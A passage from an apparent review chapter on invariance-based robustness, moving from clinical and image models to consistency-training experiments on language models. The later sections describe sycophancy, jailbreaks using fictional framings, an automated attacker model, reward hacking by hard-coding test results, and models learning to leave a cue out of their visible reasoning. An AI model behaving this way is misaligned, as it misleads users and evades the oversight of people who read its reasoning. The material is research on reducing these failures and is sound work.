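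These scores measure how well the models rank patients, on average, within the same registry and years. Vallon and colleagues did not test the models at a new hospital or look for the group with the worst predictions, so the study gives no evidence that the constraints protect against a distribution shift. It does show that a developer can remove behaviour that doctors consider wrong without losing accuracy on patients like those in the training data. The AUC alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer either model.

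In a follow-up, six clinicians compared the constrained and unconstrained models on 36 patients each, for a total of 216. For each patient, the clinician saw two unlabelled bar charts, one for each model, showing the five features that had most influenced the prediction and by how much, and then picked the better prediction. Each model was trained on 400 patients, a training set size at which the two kinds were about equally accurate.

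The clinicians chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), so they had no detectable preference overall. They were also no more confident when they chose it. They chose it more often when the two charts differed more, with the odds multiplying by about 1.34 for each extra unit on the researchers' scale of difference (*p* = 0.031). Vallon and colleagues take this as first evidence that clinicians' preferences could one day guide the training of such models.

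That interpretation is generous, since it rests on one regression in which only one clinician judged each patient. The format may also have hidden what the constraints do, because a chart for a single patient shows how much the tumour's stage contributed to that prediction, but not whether predicted survival would go up if the stage were higher. The clinicians had easily expressed that kind of knowledge when asked for it directly in the survey.

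### Product reviews with altered words

For text, Veitch and colleagues tested their two penalties on BERT, a language model from 2018 that they trained further for each task. Their first dataset consisted of Amazon clothing reviews with an artificial spurious feature. They replaced "the" and "a" in some reviews with marked versions, and arranged for the marking to match a good or bad rating only 30% of the time, so a model could improve its score by treating the marks as evidence of the opposite rating.

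They then switched the marking in each test review and counted how often the predicted rating changed. Since a rating causes the text of a review, the conditional penalty is the right one here. It reduced the changes to 1.4% of reviews with little loss of accuracy. The marginal penalty reduced them to 2.8% at best, and accuracy fell a lot when that penalty was strong enough to work.

Veitch and colleagues next used a natural feature, the reviewer's sentiment. One model predicted whether readers would find a review helpful, and another predicted whether the product carried the tag "Clothing". To test the models, they used fixed word lists to swap positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa. In both tasks, the penalty that matched the direction of cause and effect made the predictions less sensitive to the swap. They had proved only that a low penalty is necessary for invariance, so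 the experiment showed something about these models that the proof did not guarantee. The evidence is limited, though, because word lists can't change the tone of a whole review.

Veitch and colleagues also tested the same models on data in which the link between sentiment and the label weakened and then reversed. Without a penalty, accuracy fell steeply, and the helpfulness model did worse than chance under the largest shift. With the matching penalty, accuracy fell much less, though it was somewhat lower under the training conditions. They compared the models by their worst accuracy across the test sets. They set the size of the shift themselves, partly by requiring different numbers of votes for positive and negative reviews to count as helpful, so the experiment doesn't show how often the link between sentiment and helpfulness changes this sharply on a real website.

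### Training with named groups

A developer who has labelled the spurious feature can use a simpler method than a penalty on distributions. *Group distributionally robust optimization*, or Group DRO, divides the training examples into named groups and minimizes the average error of whichever group is currently worst:

minimize over *f* : max<sub>*g*</sub> (average error of *f* in group *g*)

The standard illustration is Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs in which 95% of the waterbirds in the training data appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. The label and the background define four groups. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images and wrong on every image in the two smaller groups. Ordinary training can produce such a classifier because the small groups hardly affect the average loss. Group DRO avoids this because it minimizes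 the loss of the worst group, where such a classifier would have an error of 100%.

Sagawa and colleagues (2020), who introduced the dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that the method by itself did little for large networks. A large network can fit every training example, which leaves no gap in training performance between groups for the method to correct. When they also stopped training early or restricted the size of the weights, accuracy in the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task, and average accuracy stayed high.

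If the distribution of data within each group stays the same and only the group proportions change, the error in the new environment is a weighted average of the group errors, so it can't exceed the worst group's error. This bound doesn't cover a background that nobody labelled or a change within a group, such as darker photographs.

Veitch and colleagues used the same scoring method on a dataset of sentence pairs, labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Pairs with a negation word such as "not" in the second sentence are much more often contradictions, so a model can learn to rely on the word itself. They grouped the pairs by label and by whether the second sentence contained a negation word. The conditional penalty raised accuracy in the worst group considerably and lowered overall accuracy only slightly, while the marginal penalty did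 not help. When they made the conditional penalty too strong, the model gave every pair the same label, and accuracy in the worst group fell to zero.

### When suppressing one spurious feature strengthens another

All of these methods act on features that someone has named. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li and colleagues (2023) studied image classifiers with several spurious features at once. In one of their datasets, which has two types of car, both the background and an object near the car usually match the car's type. They found that methods that reduced a model's reliance on one of these features could increase its reliance on the other.

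A small made-up regression shows why. A model estimates a quantity *y*, which has variance 1, from three noisy copies. The first is a reliable measurement with a noise variance of 1. The second and third are spurious features that are more precise in the training data, with noise variances of 1/4 and 1/2. The best linear predictor gives the three copies weights of 0.125, 0.5 and 0.25.

If the developer removes the second copy, the best weights for the other two both increase, to 0.25 for the reliable measurement and 0.5 for the third copy, the remaining spurious feature, whose weight doubles. If the third copy then reverses in a new environment and measures −*y*, the mean squared error would be 0.50 for the original model and 1.75 for the modified one. Ignoring the data and predicting the mean would give a lower error than the modified model, at 1.

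The removal would have helped if the second feature had reversed instead. Whether a partial list of spurious features is better than none therefore depends on which of them changes, and a test that alters only the named feature will always make the repair look successful. This is also a practical argument for requiring a full list of changeable mechanisms, as the surgery estimator does.

### Invariances inferred from several environments

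A developer can collect data from several environments and use an algorithm to find what stays constant across them, instead of naming the spurious features. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed the best-known method, *invariant risk minimization* (IRM), in 2019. It tries to learn a representation of the input for which the same final classifier is best in every training environment.

In a simplified version of the test in "Invariant Risk Minimization" (IRM), a model sorts coloured digits into two classes. Shape indicates the right class 75% of the time in every environment. Colour does so 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% of the time in a new one. Across two training environments of equal size, colour is right 85% of the time, so ordinary training produces a model that relies on colour and fails in the new environment. No single colour-based classifier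 is the best in both training environments, because the best probability to assign to the class a colour indicates is 0.9 in one and 0.8 in the other. IRM should therefore lead the model to use shape instead of colour.

Searching for such a representation directly is too hard, so in practice the developer minimizes

Σ<sub>*e*</sub> [ *R<sub>e</sub>*(*f*) + λ (slope of *R<sub>e</sub>*(*wf*) at *w* = 1)² ]

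where *R<sub>e</sub>*(*f*) is the model's error in environment *e* and *w* multiplies its output. If the slope is zero in every environment, no environment would benefit from slightly stretching or shrinking the model's output for its own use. The weight λ controls how strongly training enforces this.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation with the same design as the coloured-digits experiment. Colour matched the label 98% of the time in training, and then the link reversed. An ordinarily trained predictor fell to about 14% accuracy, while one restricted to shape stayed near 85%. Someone who already knew that shape was the cause chose that restriction, so the simulation supports stating the invariance but doesn't show whether an algorithm would have found it.

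*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* notes that Rosenfeld and colleagues found major failures in IRM. In the linear models they analysed, IRM could keep spurious features unless there were more training environments than independent spurious features, and few developers have data from that many hospitals. They also showed that a more flexible model can nearly satisfy IRM's invariance condition in every training environment and still behave like an ordinary model in a new environment unlike those it was trained on.

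The coloured digits also show the simplest way to fail, which is for colour to match the label 90% of the time in both training environments. Colour would then look as constant as shape, so comparing the environments could not expose it. *I-SPEC* makes the same point with chest X-rays. Suppose the training hospitals have different scanners but take images from the same positions. An algorithm may then find a predictor that is stable across the scanners, but its developers won't know whether it will remain stable if the position changes. If they state an invariance, they at least know which changes they have asked the model to withstand. However, data from several environments can reveal a change that nobody had thought of, which is why *I-SPEC* uses such data together with stated invariances.

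Benchmark results have been discouraging. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a common test for methods meant to work in new domains, and compared IRM and other methods on several image datasets. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* reports that no method systematically beat ordinary training, and Gardner and colleagues later found similar results on tabular data. These comparisons rank methods mainly by average accuracy across the held-out domains.

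IRM does a little better on worst-case error. In Liu and colleagues' Alzheimer's experiment, its largest squared error was 1.22, lower than the 1.40 for ordinary training but higher than the surgery estimator's 1.07.

### Whether causal features transfer better

If mechanisms stay the same across environments, the causes of an outcome should predict it better in a new environment than its effects or mere correlates do. Nastl and Hardt tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* on 16 tasks with real data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They trained a range of standard and specialised methods in some domains and measured their accuracy in others.

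Nastl and Hardt sorted the features for every task by hand, after consulting published research and a doctor. The diabetes task, for instance, has 25 features, and its domains are groups defined by race. They accepted four features as clear causes: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. A longer list of 17 "arguably causal" features added those that might both cause diabetes and result from it, such as weight, since diabetes treatment can cause weight gain. Six features were probably effects of diabetes, including high blood pressure and heart disease.

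Models using all the features were more accurate than models limited to causal features on all 16 tasks, in both old and new domains. The longer list of causes also did at least as well as the short one. Adding known effects to the causes improved accuracy in new domains, although in theory, effects are the riskiest features to use. Causal features also did not reduce the *drop* in accuracy between domains, which would have partly made up for their lower starting accuracy. IRM and a related method could be run only on the eight tasks with enough training domains, where they did about as well as standard models limited to the causal lists.

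The short lists put causal models at a heavy disadvantage in some tasks. In two of the hospital tasks, Nastl and Hardt accepted only five of 7,491 features as causes. But this disadvantage does not explain the result for the longer lists, which included most of the features in many tasks. Reclassifying single features did not change the findings.

In their reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) took the three tasks in which causal features had done worst and examined how much each feature's relation to the target differed between domains. The relation had changed most for many of the features labelled causal, including place of birth and race in the income prediction task. For many of the other features it had hardly changed, so a model that used them gained accuracy with little risk.

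Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the labels were wrong or that unrecorded causes were distorting the relations, and that the theory's assumptions therefore failed in these data. They also simulated a case in which causal features do win. Their target is

*y* = *ax* + *s*(**b** · **r**) + noise

where *x* is the causal feature, **r** stands for the other features, and *s* is 1 in training. With *s* still at 1, the model with all the features is better. With *s* at −1, the model with only *x* is better.

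Suppose *x* and **r** are independent, there are plenty of training data, and the noise and the term **b** · **r** each have variance 1. The formula then gives a squared error of 1 + *s*² for the causal model and 1 + (1 − *s*)² for the full model, so the full model is better whenever *s* is above one half. A developer has reason to give up the extra features only if they fear that the relation may lose more than half its strength or reverse. If it reverses completely, the full model's error is 5 and the causal model's is 2.

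Nastl and Hardt had already written that their results don't contradict the theory, whose assumptions probably fail in such data, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Machlanski and colleagues explain why using all the features worked better, but their explanation isn't reassuring for anyone who hopes to specify invariances in advance. Nastl and Hardt chose the causal features carefully and with expert advice, much as a developer would, and the features they chose were often the unstable ones.

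An invariant predictor is meant to minimize error in the worst domain that the specification allows. Both sides instead measured accuracy in one new domain, with the shift that happened to occur there, which is little guide to the worst case. The 16 tasks are good evidence that restricting a model to supposed causes will usually reduce accuracy under ordinary shifts between American states, hospitals or social groups, but weak evidence about the effect under a rare reversal like the one in the pneumonia example.

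### A few labelled cases from the new place

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why, on realistic benchmarks, invariant methods often do worse than ordinary training. Developers usually can't tell from the training environments which features are invariant. Even when they can, a model limited to those features may predict poorly in the setting where it is deployed. Kostin and colleagues therefore ask how much a developer gains from incomplete causal knowledge combined with a few labelled cases from that setting.

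In one example, a model predicts skin cancer from two groups of causes and two groups of symptoms. The new patients have different skin tones, which changes how one group of symptoms appears. The developer doesn't know whether the other group changes too. The developer can train two models on the old data, one using only the causes and one also using the symptoms that may not have changed, and choose the one that performs better on the new cases.

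For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove how many new cases a developer needs to choose the best candidate. If the best candidate's squared error is lower than the others' by Δ, the number needed is proportional to log(number of candidates)/Δ, provided the old data are plentiful and the inputs have not changed too much. To choose between two candidates whose squared errors differ by 0.01, the developer would need on the order of a hundred new cases. With far fewer, no algorithm can choose reliably, even with unlimited data from the old environments.

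Large shifts tend to produce large margins, so the choice is easiest to make where a wrong choice would do the most harm. The guarantee covers only average error in the place that supplied the cases. The developer can draw up the candidates before deployment, but the final step is reactive because choosing among them requires labels. A hospital where the outcome takes ten years to observe, as in the prostate study, could not wait for them.

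## Experiments on language models trained to ignore misleading cues

Developers of language models can sometimes train for an invariance without collecting labelled cases, because the model can supply the labels itself.

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated view even when that view is wrong. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because of this fault. A sycophantic model often answers correctly when the prompt leaves out the user's opinion. In the same way, a model may refuse a dangerous request made plainly but comply when someone presents it as a story or role-play.

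In both cases the developer can write two versions of the request. The *clean prompt* contains only the request. The *wrapped prompt* adds a misleading framing or a *cue*, which is text that points to an answer without giving evidence for it. *Consistency training* trains the model to respond to both prompts in the same way, which is the required invariance.

Paired inputs are easier to produce for language models than in medicine, because anyone can delete a misleading sentence from a prompt. The developer also doesn't need to know the right answer, as long as the model usually behaves well on the prompt without that sentence.

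### One question, five methods

Suppose a model must choose the value of 8 × 7 from (A) 54, (B) 56, (C) 63 and (D) 48. In the wrapped prompt, the user first says they think the answer is A. The model answers A 5% of the time on the clean prompt and 40% of the time on the wrapped prompt. It answers B the rest of the time.

*Bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT) comes from Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. The developer records the model's own response *y* to the clean prompt, such as "8 times 7 is 56, so B", and trains the model to write it after the wrapped prompt. The quantity to minimize is

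−log *p*(*y* | wrapped prompt)

*Activation consistency training* (ACT) works on the model's internal state. A language model splits text into *tokens* (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, minimize the average over layers and tokens of

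‖*h*(wrapped) − *h*<sub>0</sub>(clean)‖²

where *h* stands for the activations of the model in training and *h*<sub>0</sub> for those of the original model. They compare only the ending that the two prompts share. In the example this is the whole question, because the user's remark comes first. The activations for "(B) 56" should then be the same as if the user had not made the remark. ACT never trains on an answer.

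*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes *attention consistency training* (AttCT), which matches a narrower part of the computation. Each layer contains several *attention heads*, whose weights determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. A head that draws mainly on the 8 and the 7 in the clean prompt should do the same in the wrapped one. The penalty is a standard distance between the attention weights for the two prompts.

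*Rate-matching consistency training* (RMCT) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, sample many answers to both prompts and reward each wrapped answer by

−(*p* − *p*<sub>ref</sub>)(*T* − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of wrapped answers that choose A, *p*<sub>ref</sub> is the share of clean answers that do, and *T* is 1 if the answer being scored is A and 0 otherwise. An answer of A gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other answer gets 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14. The rewards shrink to zero as *p* approaches *p*<sub>ref</sub>.

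*On-policy consistency training* (OPCT) also uses fresh answers to the wrapped prompt. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, keep a frozen copy of the original model and show it the clean prompt. The copy writes nothing. It only supplies the probability it would have given to each token of the new answer, and the penalty for the token is

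log *p*(token | wrapped prompt) − log *p*<sub>0</sub>(token | clean prompt)

where *p*<sub>0</sub> belongs to the frozen copy. If the answer is A, the penalty on that letter is log(0.40/0.05), or about 2.1. If it is B, the penalty is log(0.60/0.95), or about −0.5, which makes B more likely in future.

### From GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.5 Flash

Chua and colleagues tested BCT on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. They measured how much more often the model gave a particular wrong answer with a cue than without one. BCT reduced this difference from 23 to 3 percentage points (86%) for the cue used in training, a suggestion from the user. For eight other kinds of cue that were not used in training, it reduced the average difference from 43 to 27 points (37%).

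Part of the gain came from further training alone. In a control model trained on its own answers to clean prompts, bias fell from 23 to 16 points on the suggested-answer cue and from 43 to 38 on the other cues. BCT barely helped when the cue was the order of two options, perhaps because the order adds no text that the model can learn to ignore.

Irpan and colleagues first checked whether matching activations could work at all. They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on clean multiple-choice questions. They then ran the wrapped versions, replacing the activations for the whole prompt with the clean ones. The model avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the swap. When they swapped activations at only one layer, it did so 65% of the time.

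After ACT, the same model avoided sycophancy 64% of the time, so training achieved less than half of that gain. One likely reason is that ACT compares only the shared ending of the prompts. Irpan and colleagues tried matching every token, but training became unstable.

BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally across four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and BCT did not lower accuracy on unmodified questions. Training on old GPT-3.5 answers to the same clean questions generally worked less well than BCT, which supports training on the model's own current answers.

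The two methods differed more on dangerous requests. Irpan and colleagues trained on requests that the model refused when plain but answered when wrapped. On one test set, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 67.8% of wrapped requests before BCT and 2.9% after. Averaged over two test sets, it answered 5.7% after BCT and 38.1% after ACT. But it answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that looked dangerous after BCT, compared with 88.3% after ACT. These last two figures come from fewer than 200 requests, so the difference is uncertain. Using both methods together gave about the same result as BCT alone.

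Gautam and colleagues extended the comparison to other failures and found that the best place to enforce consistency depended on the failure. Averaged over five models, AttCT reduced the effect of a suggested answer to about 2% of its original size. But BCT nearly eliminated a failure in which a model produced increasingly distressed text as a user kept rejecting its work, while all the methods that match internal states made that failure worse. BCT was also the only method that worked when an attacker had already written the first words of the model's reply.

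### Training on fresh answers

Han and colleagues argue that BCT generalises poorly because its target answers are written once, before training, and the model may memorise their style. They compared OPCT with this offline training on three open models, using 6,000 test prompts in which the user favoured a wrong answer. The models chose that answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after offline training and 8.1% after OPCT.

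Some of those choices were ordinary mistakes, since the models would have picked the same wrong option about 5.7% of the time without any cue, both before training and after OPCT. The share due to the cue therefore fell from 9.7% to 5.5% with offline training and to 2.4% with OPCT. The difference between the two methods is larger than it appears from the headline rates.

For dangerous requests, Han and colleagues trained a separate language model to attack each defended one, revising its framing after every failure. The attacker succeeded on 16.9%, 12.0% and 0% of 83 test behaviours against the three offline-trained models, on 0%, 1.2% and 0% against OPCT, and on at least 94% against the undefended models. The offline-trained models therefore withstood the attacker about 90% of the time on average. This is close to the 87% defence success rate given in the abstract, but the introduction mistakenly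 reports 87% as the attacker's success rate against the offline baseline.

The capability results are more mixed than the paper's title implies. After training against sycophancy, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b lost 15 to 35 points on three general benchmarks with the offline method and at most about 7 with OPCT. Training on dangerous requests lowered scores more, as the table shows for GPQA (hard science questions) and MATH-500 (mathematics problems).

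| Model and benchmark | Before training | Offline training | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, science | 62.6% | 3.5% | 57.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, mathematics | 90.6% | 6.8% | 88.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 57.1% | 16.7% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 80.8% | 57.4% | 59.2% |

OPCT preserved much more of gpt-oss-20b's ability, but it lowered Qwen3-8B's scores by about 20 points on both benchmarks. The collapse of gpt-oss-20b under offline training is so complete that it may be due more to the training settings than to the method. Han and colleagues made nine passes through the data for that model, at ten times the learning rate they used for OPCT, whereas Irpan and colleagues made one pass.

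The frozen copy can also receive more information than the model in training. Han and colleagues gave the frozen copy a relevant safety fact, for example that children under two should not eat whole cherry tomatoes, and trained the other model to respond as if it had also received the fact. When asked for a toddler's snack with whole cherry tomatoes, one trained model warned that they were a choking hazard. On safety topics absent from training, OPCT beat offline training on two of three models and matched it on the third. The method can therefore train a model to apply facts it has learned but doesn't use, as well as to resist bad influences.

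### Models that stop mentioning the cue

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or a second model can check it for signs of a problem. BCT trains the model to reproduce a response that doesn't mention the cue, so it discourages the model from both following the cue and mentioning it. A model could learn to leave the user's remark out of its reasoning while still giving the answer the user wanted.

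Imran and colleagues found this effect in Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b. They trained both models on one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong answer, and tested them on six kinds. They counted how often responses mentioned the cue when it had changed the model's answer to the wrong one it suggested. BCT substantially reduced these mentions, both for the trained cue and on average for the others.

RMCT rewards only the rate of the final answers, so the reasoning can vary freely. It significantly reduced mentions of the trained cue in gpt-oss-20b, but did not significantly reduce mentions of any untrained cue. BCT made the models more resistant to the trained cue than RMCT did. On the untrained cues, the two methods made Llama equally resistant, and RMCT made gpt-oss-20b more resistant than BCT did.

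RMCT needs fewer questions than BCT but more computation. Imran and colleagues used 64 questions and sampled 128 answers to each question's two prompts, or 16,384 answers in total. BCT needed at least 2,000 examples for a significant effect, but only one response per example.

### Four methods on equal data

All these experiments test only whether a model resists a cue that points to a wrong answer, but users are often right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT on the same 1,213 questions. They then tested the models with both correct and wrong cues, and the models answered with a single letter. They wrote down their predictions before each experiment, and 14 of the 27 scored outcomes matched them. Recording the predictions in advance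 makes the successful ones more credible than a list of results chosen afterwards.

Every method made the models more resistant to the cue used in training, a suggested answer. Before training, a wrong suggestion made Llama switch to the suggested answer on 55.5% of the questions it answered correctly without a cue. This fell to 35.0% with BCT, 27.4% with AttCT, 23.6% with ACT and 4.2% with RMCT. The methods protected less well against five other kinds of cue, and BCT gave Llama no protection against these on average.

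Gupta and colleagues then took questions that a model answered wrongly without a cue, both before and after training. They added a cue naming either the correct answer or another wrong answer. The table shows how often the model gave the answer named in the cue, before and after training.

| Model and method | Correct cue | Wrong cue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% |
| Gemma, ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% |
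| Gemma, AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% |
| Llama, BCT | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| Llama, ACT | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| Llama, AttCT | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| Llama, RMCT | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but they had predicted that every method would make the models follow correct cues less, and this happened in every training run on both models. They also cite Tang and Khanna, who trained two much larger reasoning models in a way equivalent to BCT and found that those models also agreed less with users who suggested the right answer.

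The protection also depended on the cue's position in the prompt. In training, the cue always came before the question. The next table shows the share of wrong-cue following that each method removed when the cue came before the question and when it came at the end of the prompt, after the answer options.

| Method | Gemma, before question | Gemma, at end | Llama, before question | Llama, at end |
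|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 95.1% | 18.0% | 72.0% | −20.7% |
| ACT | 92.0% | 9.3% | 92.5% | 7.1% |
| AttCT | 91.2% | 2.5% | 92.0% | 5.4% |
| RMCT | 92.4% | 38.2% | 97.3% | 61.5% |

The negative figure means that BCT made Llama more likely to follow a wrong cue at the end of the prompt. RMCT on Llama performed best. RMCT's apparent advantage on Gemma comes mostly from a side effect. When given no cue, the trained model answered D to about half of all questions, and a model that favours D will seem to resist any cue that names another letter. After Gupta and colleagues corrected for this, RMCT reduced Gemma's following of wrong cues at the end of the prompt by only about 10%.

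In their last test, Gupta and colleagues looked for the mechanism behind the errors that cues still caused after training. Earlier work had identified a few attention heads that carry a cue's influence to the answer. Resetting those heads to their values on the clean prompt corrected between 60% and 91% of the errors, depending on the model and method, whereas resetting randomly chosen heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. In the original models, the same operation had corrected 82% of cue errors on Gemma and 65% on Llama.

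Consistency training therefore left the route from cue to answer in place. For ACT and AttCT, most of the change was in earlier layers, which suggests that these methods reduce what reaches the heads. This may also help explain why a cue in an unfamiliar position still works, though the experiment doesn't establish that.

These models are small, and answering with a single letter leaves them no room to reason about whether the user is right. The exact percentages may not carry over to larger models that do reason. But the models stop using correct cues for a reason that does not depend on their size.

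### Why the objectives suppress correct cues

Each objective reaches its minimum when the wrapped prompt has the same effect as the clean one. In the multiplication example, BCT draws its target answers from the model's clean distribution, which is 95% B and 5% A, so the average loss is lowest when the model gives those same probabilities on the wrapped prompt. The BCT formula has no term for whether the user is right, and neither do the formulas for matching activations, attention or rates.

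If the model answers the clean prompt incorrectly and the user's cue is correct, BCT trains the model to keep its wrong answer. The training data of Gupta and colleagues contained 239 correct cues. The target answer disagreed with 144 of them for Gemma and 114 for Llama.

An ideal reasoner would treat a suggestion as evidence whenever the person making it does better than chance. Suppose a model gives option A a 30% chance, and a user who is right 80% of the time suggests A. If the user's mistakes are spread evenly over the other three options, the probability of A should rise to

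0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2/3) ≈ 0.84

Consistency training would hold it at 0.30, which is correct only if the user does no better than a random guess, which would be right 25% of the time. The cues in the shared training data were right 20% of the time, so a model had no reason to learn that suggestions are useful.

Gupta and colleagues tried to fix this by changing the BCT targets. One variant shifted each target towards the cue using the formula above, with the user's reliability set to 80% or 50%. Another used the correct labels, so that the target agreed with the cue when the cue was right. Neither variant made the models selective, as they followed both correct and wrong cues more than after ordinary BCT. The models may have been unable to tell which cues were right, since they could not work through the question first.

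BCT's dependence on cue position was easier to fix. When the training cues appeared in all four positions, BCT also worked on cues at the end of the prompt, but on Llama its effect on cues before the question fell by half.

A different objective may do better. Gupta and colleagues point to *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026), in which the cue is right in half of the training examples and the model is rewarded for correct answers, whether or not they agree with the cue. Models trained this way kept their performance when the cue was right. However, the method requires an answer key, and one of the main attractions of consistency training is that it doesn't need one.

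The underlying problem is specifying how much a cue should affect the answer, and it resembles the excessive invariance of image classifiers that ignore meaningful changes. It is easy to write a rule that the user's opinion must not affect the answer, and to train a model to follow it. A rule that the model should give the opinion as much weight as it deserves is closer to what developers want, but no pair of prompts can express it. For dangerous requests, training the model to ignore the cue entirely is often adequate, because a fictional framing rarely makes dangerous instructions acceptable.

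### Models that are already sycophantic

Consistency training gives a model no good response to copy if the model already misbehaves on the clean prompt. Africa and Mani (2026) tested this case in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, first inducing a fault in open models. To produce sycophancy, they trained the models on arithmetic problems in which the user's proposed answer was always correct and the model confirmed it. Many of the models then confirmed wrong answers too.

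They applied ACT and BCT to these models in 20 runs each. After ACT, sycophancy rose by 18.8 percentage points on average and fell in only two runs. After BCT, it rose by 10.0 points on average, but the runs varied so much that this could be chance. But ACT reduced *reward hacking* by 55.2 points, and BCT reduced it by 48.5. In reward hacking, a model games the way its work is scored, for instance by writing code that contains the expected test results.

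Africa and Mani attribute the difference from earlier findings to the models' starting points. Irpan and colleagues began with models whose clean answers were mostly not sycophantic, while the clean answers of Africa and Mani's models often were. Across all seven consistency methods that Africa and Mani tried, sycophancy fell in only a quarter of runs. Among the versions of Llama they compared, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average in models without prior training on human feedback and hardly changed in those with it. Consistency training therefore seems riskiest when a developer applies it before other training has dealt with sycophancy.

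They suggest that consistency training strengthens stable faults and weakens brittle ones. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, while reward hacking took many forms. As evidence, they report that a small and a large model differed about ten times as much in their reward-hacking answers as in their sycophantic ones. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because it compares two models on the same prompt rather than one model on clean and wrapped versions of a prompt.

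A practical step for developers is to check the clean answers before training on them. Irpan and colleagues did this by keeping only the dangerous requests that the model refused when they were worded plainly. A check for sycophancy would need correct answers to at least a sample of the questions.

### Reward models that should ignore length or style

Many language models learn from a *reward model*, which scores their answers. People who compare answers often prefer longer or better formatted ones. A reward model trained on their choices can therefore learn to reward length and formatting even when they don't improve the answer, which teaches the language model to pad its answers.

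A developer can specify invariance to length with pairs of answers to the same question *x*, where *y*′ says the same thing as *y* in more words. The two should get the same reward, *r*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*′), and training can enforce this with a penalty on the squared difference. Suppose a reward model gives one point for each useful fact and half a point for every 100 words. An answer with three facts in 200 words scores 4, and a version padded to 500 words scores 5.5. The penalty pushes the two scores together.

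A cruder method makes the reward uncorrelated with length across all answers. If answers contain one useful fact per 100 words on average, their scores rise by 1.5 points per 100 words, one point of which is for the useful fact. Removing the entire correlation would also remove the reward for being informative. Using pairs of answers avoids this, provided that the longer version adds no useful information.

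A reward model can also fail by ignoring differences that matter. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) tests reward models on similar instructions that call for different answers. It proposes one remedy for use during training and another for when the model scores an answer. Each helped, and they worked best together, but the reward models still performed far worse than people. A developer who trains a reward model to ignore style should also test whether its scores still change when the instruction does.

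Ignoring length and style would not deal with sycophancy either. Africa and Mani used a separate reward model to choose the training answers for their faulty models, and sycophancy rose again. Irpan and colleagues mention a more direct remedy by Papadatos and Freedman, who trained a simple sycophancy detector on labelled examples and subtracted its score from the reward. This remedy also requires someone to have identified the fault beforehand.

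### Failures that nobody listed

*Latent adversarial training* tries to do without a list of cues. Casper, Schulze and colleagues proposed it for this purpose in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024). During training, an opponent changes the model's activations directly, and the model learns to behave well despite the worst change the opponent can find:

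minimize over the model : max<sub>‖δ‖ ≤ ε</sub> (error when the activations are *h* + δ)

In the multiplication example, the opponent searches for any small change δ that makes the model answer A. This search doesn't require specifying in advance that users make suggestions. The change might resemble the effect of a suggestion, or of a framing no one has thought of.

The developer still has to specify what good behaviour is, because calculating the error requires a correct answer or a required refusal. ACT needs no such label, but the developer has to know the cue. If the limit ε is too small, the training misses real cues, and if it is too large, the opponent can turn the question into a different one whose correct answer really is A. Irpan and colleagues note that the method requires an adversarial training loop, which theirs avoids, but they did not compare the two in an experiment, so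 it is unclear how much protection against unlisted cues a developer loses by choosing the simpler method.

AI agents can search for remedies to failures that someone has already listed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues report that AI agents working as researchers at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

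This strengthens the case for describing failure modes precisely, since agents can work at scale on a failure that a program can score. It also makes a poor measure more harmful. An agent assigned to reduce sycophancy, and scored only on cases where the user's suggestion is wrong, could do well by making a model ignore its users altogether. Gupta and colleagues show that ordinary consistency training already moves models far toward ignoring users, and that testing with correct suggestions is enough to reveal this.

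## Stress tests and formal proofs on finished models

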